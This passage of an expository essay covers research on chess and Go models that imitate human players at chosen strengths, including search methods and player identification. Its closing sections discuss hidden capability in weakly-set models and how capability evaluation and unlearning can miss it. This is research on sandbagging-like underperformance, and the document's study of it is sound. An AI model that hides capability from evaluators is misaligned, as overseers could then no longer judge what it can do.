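The personal models could identify players. The researchers ran all 400 models on 100 games by an unknown player and picked the model that predicted the most moves, which was that player's own model 98% of the time. A model is only 4 or 5 percentage points more accurate on its own player than on others, but 100 games are enough to detect the difference. If they contain 3,000 moves by the player, chance shifts a model's accuracy by only about 0.9 points.

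Openings are a large part of this signature. With just 10 games, the method identified 86% of players from all their moves, but only 11% when it ignored the first 30 half-moves. (A random guess would be right 0.25% of the time.) With 100 games, it identified 99% of players from their mistakes alone, using only moves that lowered the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points. This could help a coach find someone's habitual errors, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that it could also expose anonymous players or help someone prepare against a particular opponent.

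Very few people have played enough for this method. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the requirement to about 20 games with a method called Maia4All:

1. They choose prototype players with long records, spread evenly over the rating bands, and give each one a separate embedding. Further training adjusts these embeddings and the rest of Maia-2 together.
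2. A second network looks at a new player's games and estimates which prototypes the player most resembles.
3. The program blends those prototypes' embeddings to get a starting point for the new player.
4. It then adjusts only the new player's embedding, leaving the rest of the network fixed so that a few games can't distort it.

For 110 new players with about 20 games each, ordinary Maia-2 matched 51.5% of their later moves and Maia4All matched 53.2%. The first step, retraining the network, didn't help by itself. The retrained network matched 50.1% when the new player's embedding came only from their rating. Starting from similar prototypes raised this to 51.7%, and adjusting the embedding raised it to 53.2%.

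Tang and colleagues describe Maia4All as 250 times more data-efficient than the 2022 method. That is fair for the first 1.8 points or so, which Maia4All gained from 20 games and the 2022 method from 5,000. But the 2022 method gained 5.2 points from 40,000 games, so 20 games probably capture only part of what makes a player distinctive.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that accuracy ignores the natural variation in a person's choices. *Perplexity* partly addresses this because it uses the probability the model gave to the move actually played. A model that always spread its probability evenly over four moves, including the one played, would have a perplexity of 4. With 20 games, Maia4All lowered perplexity from 4.53 to 4.30, so its probabilities improved as well as its accuracy.

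The strongest players are harder to imitate. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' early attempts with grandmasters didn't bring the same gains, perhaps because grandmasters often play near-optimal moves that ordinary engines already predict well. *Matilda* (2026) starts from Maia-3 and models how individuals and players above 2500 deviate from it. It does the same for Go, starting from a KataGo network that predicts human moves for a chosen strength and historical period.

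### Describing the player in words

UniMaia replaces the rating setting with a written description. Siu and Istead started from a strong Leela network with the Chessformer design and kept it fixed. A language model turns the description into numbers, and an added branch uses them to correct the Leela network's calculations at each layer. The corrections start at zero, so before training UniMaia plays exactly like the original Leela network. The branch then learns from human games which corrections make the moves fit the description.

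To train UniMaia, Siu and Istead filled about 2,200 text templates with recorded facts about each game, such as the players' ratings, the time limit and the opening. On 25,000 positions with such descriptions, UniMaia matched 55.9% of moves, compared with 53.9% for Allie, which can't read the descriptions. On the blitz positions from Allie's own test, Allie matched 56.4% and UniMaia 55.5%.

As the rating in the description increases, UniMaia's move probabilities mostly change smoothly, with some fluctuation in openings where many moves are reasonable. At very low ratings, the model partly returns to stronger play. Lichess did not allow ratings below 600 for most of the period the training games cover, so the branch never learned to correct Leela for ratings that low.

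A written description also controls the model less exactly than a number does. The model's page, *UniMaia*, gives the example "A cautious club player is playing White." It warns that small changes in wording can change the moves and that the model may not follow the description. I doubt "cautious" has much reliable effect, since the game records behind the templates don't identify which players were cautious. Siu and Istead tested the model only on recorded games, so there is no evidence yet about whether people would recognize the player they asked for.

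### One design, two sets of weights

Monroe and colleagues also used Chessformer to make Leela stronger. In matches of 2,000 games, Leela played 105 to 112 Elo points stronger with Chessformer than with an older network of about the same size. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks won several computer tournaments, beating Stockfish in the final of one. The researchers conclude that human compatibility and strong performance "need not be opposing goals".

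This is true of the design. The same arrangement of squares and attention helps with both strong play and human play, so researchers don't need a separate design for each. But the strong Leela network and Maia-3 are different models. The Leela network learned to predict the moves Leela's search preferred in games against itself, while Maia-3 learned to predict the moves people made in blitz games. Monroe and colleagues don't report how often the strong network matches human moves, or how strong Maia-3 is.

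In Siu and Istead's results, the original Maia networks matched 50.4% of human moves on Allie's blitz positions. Their Leela network, a stronger player with a better design, matched only 41.3% before any adaptation.

A model can't both imitate players at a given rating and play the strongest move in every position. If most players at some rating castle in an opening trap where the knight capture is better, an accurate model of them has to predict castling, while a strong engine has to choose the capture. The two goals conflict wherever people usually make mistakes, and they conflict less as the players being imitated get stronger.

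UniMaia offers some support for a weaker version of the claim. It kept the strong Leela network unchanged and learned its corrections from about 67 million positions. Maia-2 learned from more than 9 billion, yet UniMaia predicted human moves better. Much of what a network learns in order to win therefore seems useful for predicting people's moves, even though the network often chooses different moves than they do.

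## Using search to match strong players

A model can predict strong players' moves well and still lose to them nearly every time. Without search, the chess model Allie matched 55.7% of human moves but scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400. Move-matching accuracy gives every position the same weight, so a program that copies a strong player for 39 moves and drops a rook on the 40th is rated highly accurate, even though that one blunder will usually lose the game.

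Copies of weaker players can have the opposite problem. If the program always plays its most probable move, it may be much stronger than the people it learned from.

### Why imitation misses the target rating

*Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) explains the excess strength with an example. Suppose that in some Go position, six players in ten find a winning move and the other four play a losing one. A model with exactly the right probabilities that always plays its top choice will win from there every time, because it in effect takes a majority vote among the players.

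A majority vote removes individual lapses but not errors that most people share. In the opening-trap position, 60% of the imaginary beginners castle and 10% find the winning knight capture, so the majority choice is always to castle.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured the effect in chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained three networks on Lichess games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The networks received only the written list of moves and had to infer the board position from it. The researchers then varied the temperature T, raising each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling the results. At T = 1 the program samples from the model's original probabilities, and near T = 0 it almost always plays the most probable move.

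At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above the best players in their data. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where the lower temperature avoided a serious mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best member of the group it copies. If it copies the group perfectly and samples at T = 1, its expected result is the average of the members' results, which can't be higher than the best member's.

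The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its training data. Another possible explanation is that a fairly small network that isn't given the board position can't get past about 1500, since the other two networks also reached only about that level. The ratings are also indirect, because they come from 300 games per network against Stockfish, which the researchers had rated through games against Maia rather than people.

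Sampling at T = 1 also has a problem. Hsueh and Ikeda tested KataGo's human-imitation network against three Go programs of known strength, playing 200 games against each.

| Opponent | Network's rank setting | Wins when always playing the top move | Wins when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go, about 8 kyu | 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| Pachi, about 3 kyu | 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| Pachi, about 2 dan | 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% |

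(Kyu ranks are lower than dan ranks. They count down towards 1 as players improve, while dan ranks count up.)

A network that copied players perfectly and sampled its moves should have been about as strong as they were, but networks make small errors that add up over a long game. If a network gives a losing move one percentage point too much probability on every turn, it has a 33% chance of playing at least one extra losing move in 40 turns.

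A temperature slightly below 1 brought the network's average strength close to its opponents'. With temperatures of about 0.83, 0.95 and 0.83, the network won 51%, 49% and 48% of its games against the three opponents. Each test used 100 games and a small correction, described below, that made the network play closer to the opponent's last move. Hsueh and Ikeda found no clear pattern in which temperature suited which rank, so the temperature has to be tuned for each setting.

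Lowering the temperature can at most make a model play its top choice every time, and that isn't good enough to match strong players. Against 2500-rated opponents, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 when it sampled its moves and 2260 when it always played its top move, so removing the random lapses closed only about a third of the gap. Jacob and colleagues had proposed search as a way to close such gaps, because it can catch a blunder before the program plays it.

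### How Allie decides how long to search

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2025) describes Allie, which treats a chess game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Allie's network started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and was then trained on 91 million blitz games that people played on Lichess in 2022.

At every turn the network produces three outputs:

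- a policy, which includes a probability of resigning;
- the number of seconds a person would spend on the move;
- a value between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win.

Allie's predicted thinking times have a correlation of 0.70 with the times people took, though they tend to be too short. Allie also resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in only 0.1% of those where the human played on.

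The value output predicts results about as well as Stockfish does after searching a million positions, even though it learned only from the results of human games. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Allie's network receives the players' ratings and Stockfish doesn't.

Allie's search is ordinary Monte Carlo tree search using the policy and value outputs, except that the number of simulations varies:

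simulations = c × predicted thinking time in seconds.

Allie runs c simulations for each second the network predicts a person would spend on the move. The researchers set c so that Allie would run 50 simulations per move on average. If c were 10, Allie would run 10 simulations for a recapture predicted to take one second and 150 for a move predicted to take 15 seconds.

In ordinary tree search, going from 10 simulations to 150 would also weaken the anchor by a factor of almost four. Allie would then depart furthest from human play in the positions where people think hardest. To prevent this, the researchers raise c_puct in proportion to the square root of the number of simulations, which keeps λ roughly constant. A longer search then gives Allie better estimates of move values without reducing the penalty for unusual moves.

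### Allie's games against people

The researchers tested whether Allie could match its opponents' strength by putting four versions of it on Lichess, along with the Maia network closest to each opponent's rating. Over several weeks, 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against the five programs.

The researchers sorted the games into 200-point groups by the human player's rating. For each group they calculated the program's performance rating, which is the opponents' average rating plus an adjustment for the score (scoring 75% adds 193 points). The *skill calibration error* is the gap between the program's performance rating and the average rating of the people in that group.

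| Program | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, closest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling from its policy | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move, always set to 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 simulations on every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, simulations matched to thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

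A mean error of 49 points is very small. If the games were spread evenly, each program would have played about 190 games in each group, so chance alone would shift its performance rating by about 25 points. Even a perfectly matched program would then have a mean error of about 20 points, because errors in either direction count as positive.

More surprisingly, the version that varied its search performed 210 points better against 2500-rated players than the other searching version, though both averaged 50 simulations per move. That difference is too large to be chance unless the group contained very few games. Concentrating the same amount of search where people would stop to think evidently prevents more of the mistakes that lose games.

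Search was less useful for matching weak players. Against 1100-rated players, the version with no search performed only 34 points too well, while the one with variable search performed 96 points too well. Weak players miss things that even a few simulations will find, so using a single search rule for everyone makes imitations of beginners slightly too strong.

In a survey after their games, 28.9% of Allie's opponents strongly agreed that it was humanlike, compared with 24.8% of Maia's. The gap was wider for enjoyment, at 38.6% against 27.5%.

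But many players complained that Allie blundered late in the game. Others noticed that it sometimes took a long time to move when there was only one reasonable move. One player, rated about 2000, found it odd that Allie waited several seconds before taking a rook, because a person who had planned the combination would have taken it immediately. Allie predicts a thinking time separately for each move and doesn't carry over a plan from the previous one. Another player thought Allie was too willing to trade pieces when it was a piece behind.

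Allie can make the late blunders that players complained about even though it predicts human moves more accurately as the game goes on, especially in the last few turns. Many late moves are easy to predict, which raises its average accuracy, and one bad endgame move barely lowers that average but may lose the game. The players also knew they were facing a program, which may have made them quicker to see its mistakes as mechanical.

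### A search that aims for a chosen rank

Allie targets a playing strength by giving its network a rating. In *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) instead build the target strength into the search. Their program, SE-MCTS, uses a network that gives each Go move a *strength score*, which is higher for moves typical of stronger players.

The network learned these scores from 495,000 online games, divided equally among 11 ranks from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan. In each training step, it scored seven randomly chosen moves from every rank and averaged the scores for each rank. Training adjusted the scores so that the averages matched the order of the ranks. The researchers added an artificial lowest rank of random moves so that the network would also learn to give low scores to moves that people never play.

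The scores identify a player's level very accurately. Given 15 games by players of one rank, the network identified the correct rank more than 80% of the time. An earlier method, which trained a network to classify moves by rank, was correct only 49% of the time when given 100 games.

During search, SE-MCTS compares the average strength score along each line of play with the score typical of the target rank. It then replaces the policy's probability τ(a) in the PUCT bonus with

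τ(a) − c₁ × δ(a),

where δ(a) is the mismatch, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and c₁ sets how much the mismatch counts. Suppose c₁ is 0.2. A move with a probability of 40% and the largest possible mismatch counts as 20%, so the search prefers to explore a 30% move that suits the target rank exactly. A move can be a poor match because it is too strong as well as because it is too weak.

The previous method, SA-MCTS, ran the same search for every rank and changed only how it chose the final move. It played more weakly by picking less-visited moves more often. Chen and colleagues compared SA-MCTS and SE-MCTS with plain tree search and with a version of SE-MCTS trained without the random moves.

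| Program | Human moves matched in Go | Wins against SE-MCTS set to 5 dan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tree search | 50.35% | 92% (one strength only) |
| SA-MCTS | 42.56% | 8% to 76%, depending on the setting |
| SE-MCTS without random moves in training | 52.87% | 0% to 6%, whatever the setting |
| SE-MCTS | 51.33% | 4% to 74%, depending on the setting |

SE-MCTS is almost 9 points more accurate than SA-MCTS at matching human moves, but only 1 point more accurate than plain search. Most of its lead over SA-MCTS comes from SA-MCTS's random choices, which made it much less human than plain search. The pattern is similar in chess, where SE-MCTS scored 47.25%, plain search 46.56% and SA-MCTS 40.21%. The main achievement of SE-MCTS is that it can change its strength without losing accuracy.

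Of the four versions, the one trained without random moves matched the most human moves but lost almost every game. According to Chen and colleagues, the search led it to moves that are rare in human games, and its strength scores for those moves were unreliable.

No people played against SE-MCTS, so the results show that its settings are in the right order but not that its 3-dan setting plays like a 3-dan person. Its 9-dan setting beat its 5-dan setting only 74% of the time. A human 9-dan player would probably beat a 5-dan player more often, so the top settings may still be too weak.

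### KataGo's human network

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, normally learns from self-play. In July 2024 its developers released an additional network that predicts human moves. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as covering players of all ranks and time periods. Users can have it imitate amateurs ranked from 20 kyu to 9 dan, or professionals from a chosen year between 1800 and 2023.

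The human network runs alongside the usual one. According to KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, users can change the example configuration, which imitates 5-kyu players, to imitate other ranks or to play in a human style at a much higher level. Playing at that higher level resembles human-regularized search, since it combines a human policy with a superhuman program's judgment. However, the details are left to the configuration files, and the release notes don't specify whether KataGo weighs the two with a penalty like λ in piKL.

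The release notes compare the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (*reading* is the Go term for looking ahead) and say the network will be less accurate for high-dan players, who read sharply. Earlier programs had a similar limit. According to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, networks imitating people had long reached low or middle dan levels without search, well short of professional strength.

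People tend to answer close to the opponent's last move, but Hsueh and Ikeda also found that the network's moves were much further away, especially for weaker players. For 16-kyu players, the average distance was 11.6, compared with 6.6 for real moves, on a scale where an adjacent point is 2 away. They note that the network doesn't take the last few positions as input, which probably explains the difference.

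They corrected for this by giving nearby moves more weight. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 46.8% for 16-kyu players, but only from 56.3% to 57.8% for 9-dan players. The correction had little effect on playing strength. A model that copies human players therefore misses some of their habits, which search would not supply.

### Matilda: an engine's opinion of human candidates

Allie searches with a value function that it learned from people. *Matilda* (2026) instead brings in a superhuman engine and learns from human games when to listen to it. The method has four steps:

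1. Maia-3, the most accurate predictor of human chess moves, lists its 16 most probable moves. Even for players rated above 3000, the move actually played is on this list 99.7% of the time.
2. Stockfish evaluates each of the 16, searching to a depth of 14 half-moves.
3. A small network compares the candidates, using Maia-3's probabilities, Stockfish's evaluations and the time limit of the game. It produces an adjustment for each move.
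4. The program multiplies the probability of each candidate by e raised to its adjustment, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

If Maia-3 gave the knight capture in the trap position a 10% chance, an adjustment of 2 for that move alone would raise it to 45%. Before training, every adjustment is zero, so Matilda starts out identical to Maia-3.

This is close to the piKL formula, which multiplies the human probability by exp(Q/λ). But piKL's adjustment always rises with a move's value, while Matilda learns whatever adjustment best predicts people's moves. It could learn to give Stockfish's evaluations no weight if they didn't help.

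The table shows how much Matilda reduces Maia-3's cross-entropy, so larger figures mean better predictions. The last column comes from a separate experiment with two models that share Matilda's design and were trained on a smaller set of games by players rated above 2800. The only difference between the two was that one received Stockfish's evaluations.

| Players' rating | Positions | Matilda's improvement over Maia-3 | Improvement due to Stockfish in the paired models |
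|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 723,280 | 0.5% | not tested |
| 2600–2700 | 283,467 | 0.6% | not tested |
| 2700–2800 | 113,470 | 0.6% | not tested |
| 2800–2900 | 313,492 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 89,426 | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 36,650 | 21.9% | 9.6% |

Above a rating of 3000, the typical probability the model gave the human's move rose from 31% to 40%, and accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.2%. Some of this improvement comes from including slower games, which Maia-3 never trained on. In blitz games alone, the improvement above 3000 is 18.5%.

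The sudden jump at 2800 is partly a result of how the experiment worked, so it may not mark the point where calculation starts to matter. Stockfish evaluated all positions from players above 2800. Below that level it evaluated only those from slower games, so Matilda had no engine evaluations for most of these positions. Among players rated 2700 to 2800, the improvement was 0.4% in blitz and 6.8% in slower games. Some of that difference is also because Maia-3 wasn't trained on slower games. The small gains below 2800 don't show that an engine would be useless there.

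The paired models are the best evidence that the engine matters. Without Stockfish, the extra training data and the re-ranking network improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. Replacing Stockfish with Lc0, which searches in a very different way, gave almost the same results up to a rating of 3000 and a smaller gain of 6.6% above it. But the full model also had extra training on players above 3000, and there was no version with the same training but without the engine, so it isn't clear how much of the 21.9% gain comes from Stockfish.

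In Go, a similar model combined KataGo's human network with evaluations from a KataGo search. Adding the search evaluations made no measurable difference when predicting strong amateurs' moves, but improved predictions of professionals' moves by 1.8% in games from 2014–15 and 2.2% in games from 2025. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, so the professionals in the 2014–15 games can't have learned these moves from modern Go programs.

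The contrast with amateurs is less certain because the searches were different. KataGo searched each of the 16 candidates separately for professionals, but for amateurs it ran one shorter search over 24 candidates and evaluated only about a third of them.

### Engine games in the data

Copying an engine may be the most accurate way to predict the moves of the highest-rated accounts on Lichess, because many of those accounts are engines. Matilda's developer checked every account for an official bot label or a flag for breaking the site's rules, including those against cheating. Labelled or flagged accounts supplied 12% to 42% of the unfiltered data for ratings of 2800 to 2900, 59% to 77% for 2900 to 3000, and 76% to 98% above 3000. There were almost none among players rated 1000 to 2500.

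*Matilda* excludes these accounts from both training and testing, which leaves only 154 accounts above 3000. Otherwise, a model of "3000-rated people" would mostly model engines, and giving it Stockfish's evaluations would improve its predictions simply because engines had chosen most of the moves.

This may affect other models, including Allie, whose training data came from the same site. Its developers gave each 100-point rating band roughly equal weight, which increases the influence of the highest bands. Engine games in those bands could have made Allie stronger at its top settings, but its tests against people stopped at about 2600, where the problem is probably much smaller.

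The filter also can't catch cheaters whom Lichess hasn't flagged. Someone who secretly uses an engine for a few moves per game would make Stockfish's evaluations look like a good guide to human thought. Matilda improved on Maia-3 by 21.9% for the group but only 6.2% for Magnus Carlsen, the only publicly identified player above 3000 in the paper's case studies. This pattern is consistent with undetected cheating, but the Carlsen figure comes from just 373 positions, and he may simply be unusual. The Go results are less vulnerable to this problem because the professional games came from official tournaments.

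### Human thought or missing strength

Adding search to a model that imitates strong players makes the model stronger and usually better at predicting their moves. The predictions could improve because search reproduces some of the players' thinking, or because strong players and search both tend to find good moves.

*Matilda* argues for the first explanation. It draws on the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who described how chess masters pick out a few promising moves and then check them in depth. In this account, Maia-3 picks out the moves and Stockfish checks them. The engine helped most, with a 41% improvement, when Maia-3's top move was a tactical mistake and the player chose Stockfish's top move instead. Players rated above 3000 avoided these mistakes 83% of the time, compared with a baseline of 35%.

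The same breakdown also fits the second explanation. When players chose a move other than Stockfish's top move, as they did in about half of all positions above 2800, the engine's evaluations made the predictions about 4% worse. A good model of human calculation should also help predict when that calculation goes wrong. Matilda seems to have learned mainly that very strong players often choose Stockfish's top move.

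Time pressure is another problem for the first explanation. If the engine were approximating human calculation, it should help less when people have little time to calculate. But Matilda's advantage over Maia-3 was 4.1% when players had less than 10 seconds left and 2.6% when they had more than a minute. The two groups may contain players of different strengths, which could hide the expected effect. Jacob and colleagues found that search helped more in slower games. Their search was short and used a value function learned from people, so it may have been closer to human calculation than Stockfish is.

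Some of the gain may not require looking ahead. When Hsueh and Ikeda directly combined the move predictions of KataGo's human and self-play networks, accuracy in predicting professionals' moves rose from 55.5% to 56.8% for games from 2012 and from 56.6% to 58.6% for games from 2022. This combination involved no search, so the improvement came from the self-play network's better estimates of which moves are good.

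Allie provides the most direct comparison because one version searches more when it predicts that a person would think longer, and another doesn't. Varying the search this way made Allie much stronger against experts, but both versions matched 55.9% of human moves. If the variable search were a better model of how people think, it should also have predicted their moves better. So far, there is much stronger evidence that search adds missing playing strength than that it models human thought.

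In a further experiment with Matilda, a simple model predicted, before any search, which positions would benefit most from an engine's evaluation. Using half the computation, it captured 82% of the full gain, compared with 51% when the program chose positions without regard to the benefit. The paper suggests that people may concentrate their attention on these same positions. Comparing them with the positions where players spend the most time would show whether that is true.

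## What a model set to play weakly still knows

A model that imitates weak players has to pass over moves that the same network finds at a higher rating setting. Tang and colleagues give the example of a chess puzzle with a checkmate in one move. With the rating set to 1100, Maia-2 gives the mating move a probability of 22% and ranks another move higher. From 1500 upwards it ranks the mating move first, and at 1900 it gives that move a probability of 45%.

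The network's weights are the same at every setting, so there are two possible explanations for the weak move. The low rating might stop the network from computing what is happening on the board, or the network might compute this as usual but use it less when choosing a move.

A model that plays weakly may be limited only in its *behaviour*, in which case a small change could bring out stronger play. No such change will help if its *capability* is limited. Anyone who judges what a system can do by watching what it does needs to know which limit applies. *Playing Dumb* tries to determine this for Maia-2.

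### Positions where the rating decides the move

The researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 of its rating settings, always giving both players the same rating. They selected the positions where Maia-2 chose a worse move at low settings, switched once to the engine's best move and stayed with it at every higher setting. Of these, they kept only the positions where the move at the lowest setting was a blunder, meaning it lowered the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points. This left about 1.15 million positions.

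To measure what the network knows about these positions, they wrote 172 yes-or-no questions, or concepts, that a simple program can answer from the current board:

- 128 concepts ask whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, with 64 for each side's pieces.
- 4 cover the safety of the kings and queens, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen.
- 17 cover pins and forks (a fork is an attack on two or more valuable pieces at once).
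- 23 cover other features of the position, such as having both bishops or controlling an open file.

In 93.6% of the positions, the high-setting move dealt with at least one concept that the low-setting move did not. For example, the low-setting move might leave an attacked knight where it was.

The list leaves out anything that requires looking ahead. In the opening-trap position, White attacks the black pawn once and Black defends it once, so the pawn doesn't count as under-defended. The pin on White's knight isn't covered either, because the list includes only pins against a king. None of the 172 concepts would explain why taking the pawn wins.

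### What the probes found

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal state as input. After each of Maia-2's two attention blocks, that state is a list of 1,024 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is high enough. Researchers prefer simple probes because a more complex one might compute features that the network itself doesn't use, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains.

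The researchers trained a separate probe for every concept, block and rating setting, using equal numbers of yes and no positions so guessing would score 50%. On held-out positions, the probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about 0.6 percentage points between rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate when applied to states from the lowest one.

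The low setting evidently doesn't erase this information, which is unsurprising given Maia-2's design. The rating enters only in the two attention blocks, after the network has processed the board. Each block adds its results to the existing state instead of replacing it, so facts about attacked pieces can pass straight through. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns about this kind of case, in which a probe picks up information left over from earlier processing that the rest of the network never uses.

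Maia-3 would be a harder test, because it receives the ratings together with the board at the start. Monroe and colleagues found internal features in Maia-3 that respond to forks and pins on particular squares, but they did not compare these features across rating settings.

An earlier experiment on Maia-2 also complicates the result. Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, and these worked better at higher rating settings. Their probes for simpler facts, such as whether a player has two bishops, worked about equally well at every setting. Most of the 172 concepts resemble these simpler facts. A low setting may therefore leave the network's record of the pieces intact while making its judgement of who is winning harder to read.

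### Getting the stronger move out

Since probes can't show whether information affects the choice of move, the researchers also intervened in the network. They first retrained only its final layer, which turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the model's parameters, so the internal states before it did not change. They trained a separate layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, with states from all 11 rating settings as input and the best move as the target.

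In the second intervention, the researchers kept the original final layer and changed the internal state. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the state's 1,024 numbers as 16,384 features, most of which are zero in any one position. For each concept, they found the features that best indicated its presence, multiplied up to 20 of them by a factor between 2 and 20, and converted the result back into an internal state. As a control, they did the same with random features.

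The table shows how often each version chose the best move on new positions.

| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
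| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The first column partly reflects how the researchers chose the positions. In those positions, the original model is always wrong at the lowest setting and always right at the highest, which the table leaves out. Retraining could therefore only improve accuracy at the lowest setting and only reduce it at the highest.

The gains at low settings are still large. At the settings where the original model got a position wrong, retraining the layers cut the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%, and amplifying the concept features cut it to 32.1%.

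A retrained layer might have learned special rules for the low-rating states. To check, the researchers trained new layers using only states from the highest setting. These layers still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so the low-rating states must be similar enough to the high-rating ones for the same readout to work on both.

*Playing Dumb* also tested each layer on positions involving a concept other than the one it was retrained on. The layers did worse than the original model on these positions in every band except the lowest. The paper takes this as evidence that retraining brought out knowledge of particular concepts and did not just produce a stronger player overall.

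### How much help the interventions gave

The drop on other concepts might also occur because the layer learned to favour particular moves rather than to recognise the concept. Suppose the concept is an under-defended black piece on e5. The researchers kept a position for this concept only if the best move dealt with the threat, for instance by capturing the piece, and the low-setting move didn't. A layer that had learned little more than to favour captures on e5 would do very well on these positions and badly on others.

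A chess player has to notice which of several threats matters most. Here the researchers made that judgment for the model by choosing the layer to match the position. The experiment doesn't show that any single retrained layer would make Maia-2 play a better game at its 1100 setting.

Amplifying features has the same problem, since the researchers chose which concept to amplify. But the network's original final layer still turns the concept into a move, so the connection between the two must already have been there. The rise from 14.4% to 42.7% is therefore probably better evidence of unused knowledge than the larger rise to 82.8%.

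The choice of positions also guarantees part of the conclusion. Maia-2 solves every position in the experiment at its highest rating setting, so its weights must contain what the network needs to find the move. The experiment adds evidence that much of the necessary information is still present in the internal state when the rating is low. It can't show that the network encodes better moves than it plays at its highest setting, because the target moves were all ones it already played there.

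*Playing Dumb* says that its results support the second explanation but show neither that it is the only one nor where in the network the rating normally has its effect.

### Hidden strength in whole games

An earlier experiment avoided the problem of telling the model which threat matters. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on the written moves of 16 million Lichess games. The model received no ratings, but estimating the players' skill helps predict their moves. A probe on the trained model distinguished players below 1550 from players above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. *Playing Dumb* doesn't include this useful comparison for its own probes.

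Karvonen then averaged the model's internal states over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's state throughout new games. Each version played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300.

| Start of the game | Original model | Skill difference added | Skill difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
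| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

When a game began with random moves, the model could play much better than it did. Karvonen suggests that it inferred from the strange opening that the players were weak, and predicted weak moves to match. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

From the normal position, the same change added less than 3 points. Karvonen attributes this to the training data, where the average player, rated 1690, was already stronger than the model, so imitating those players didn't require it to play below its ability. If so, the model was already playing close to its limit from that position. But a failed attempt to bring out more strength is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better method might have worked.

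### Networks that learned only from weak players

Maia-2 learned from players at every level, so its weights had to hold what it needs to predict both strong and weak moves. By contrast, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues trained each original Maia network on a single rating band, so Maia 1100 was never trained to predict a 1900-rated player's moves.

Simple probes would probably work on Maia 1100 too, since even a weak player's next move often depends on which pieces are under attack. But retraining its final layer might recover far fewer strong moves, because its training didn't reward the network for finding them. Running the *Playing Dumb* experiments on Maia 1100 would also show how much of the 82.8% comes from the narrow choice of positions.

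*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes leaving out the relevant training data as the most intuitive way to prevent a capability. In chess, leaving out stronger players' games doesn't precisely limit how well a model can play. Maia 1100 solved a mate-in-one puzzle that Maia 1700 got wrong, and a network that always plays its most probable move can be stronger than all the players it learned from.

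Research on language models supports the same distinction between changing a model's output and never teaching it the skill. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that a model trained to match the outputs of another model that lacks a capability can still have that capability, and an attacker can recover it. Training a new network to copy those outputs kept the wanted behaviour but not the capability.

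How deeply training changes a model also matters. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained language models to play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe that separates true statements from false ones, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After training on 300 answers in character, a large model gave in-character answers to 98.4% of questions about its identity, but the false beliefs of the figure's era moved only 0.05 towards true. More extensive character training moved them by 0.12. (The researchers acknowledge that such probes might measure how plausible a statement sounds.)

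### When the limit is a setting

Playing like an 1100-rated person is a limit on Maia-2's behaviour, which the user can lift by changing the rating, at least up to the level of the strongest players the model learned to imitate. UniMaia has even more hidden ability. Siu and Istead left a strong Leela network unchanged inside the model, so removing the added branch would restore the original network's play.

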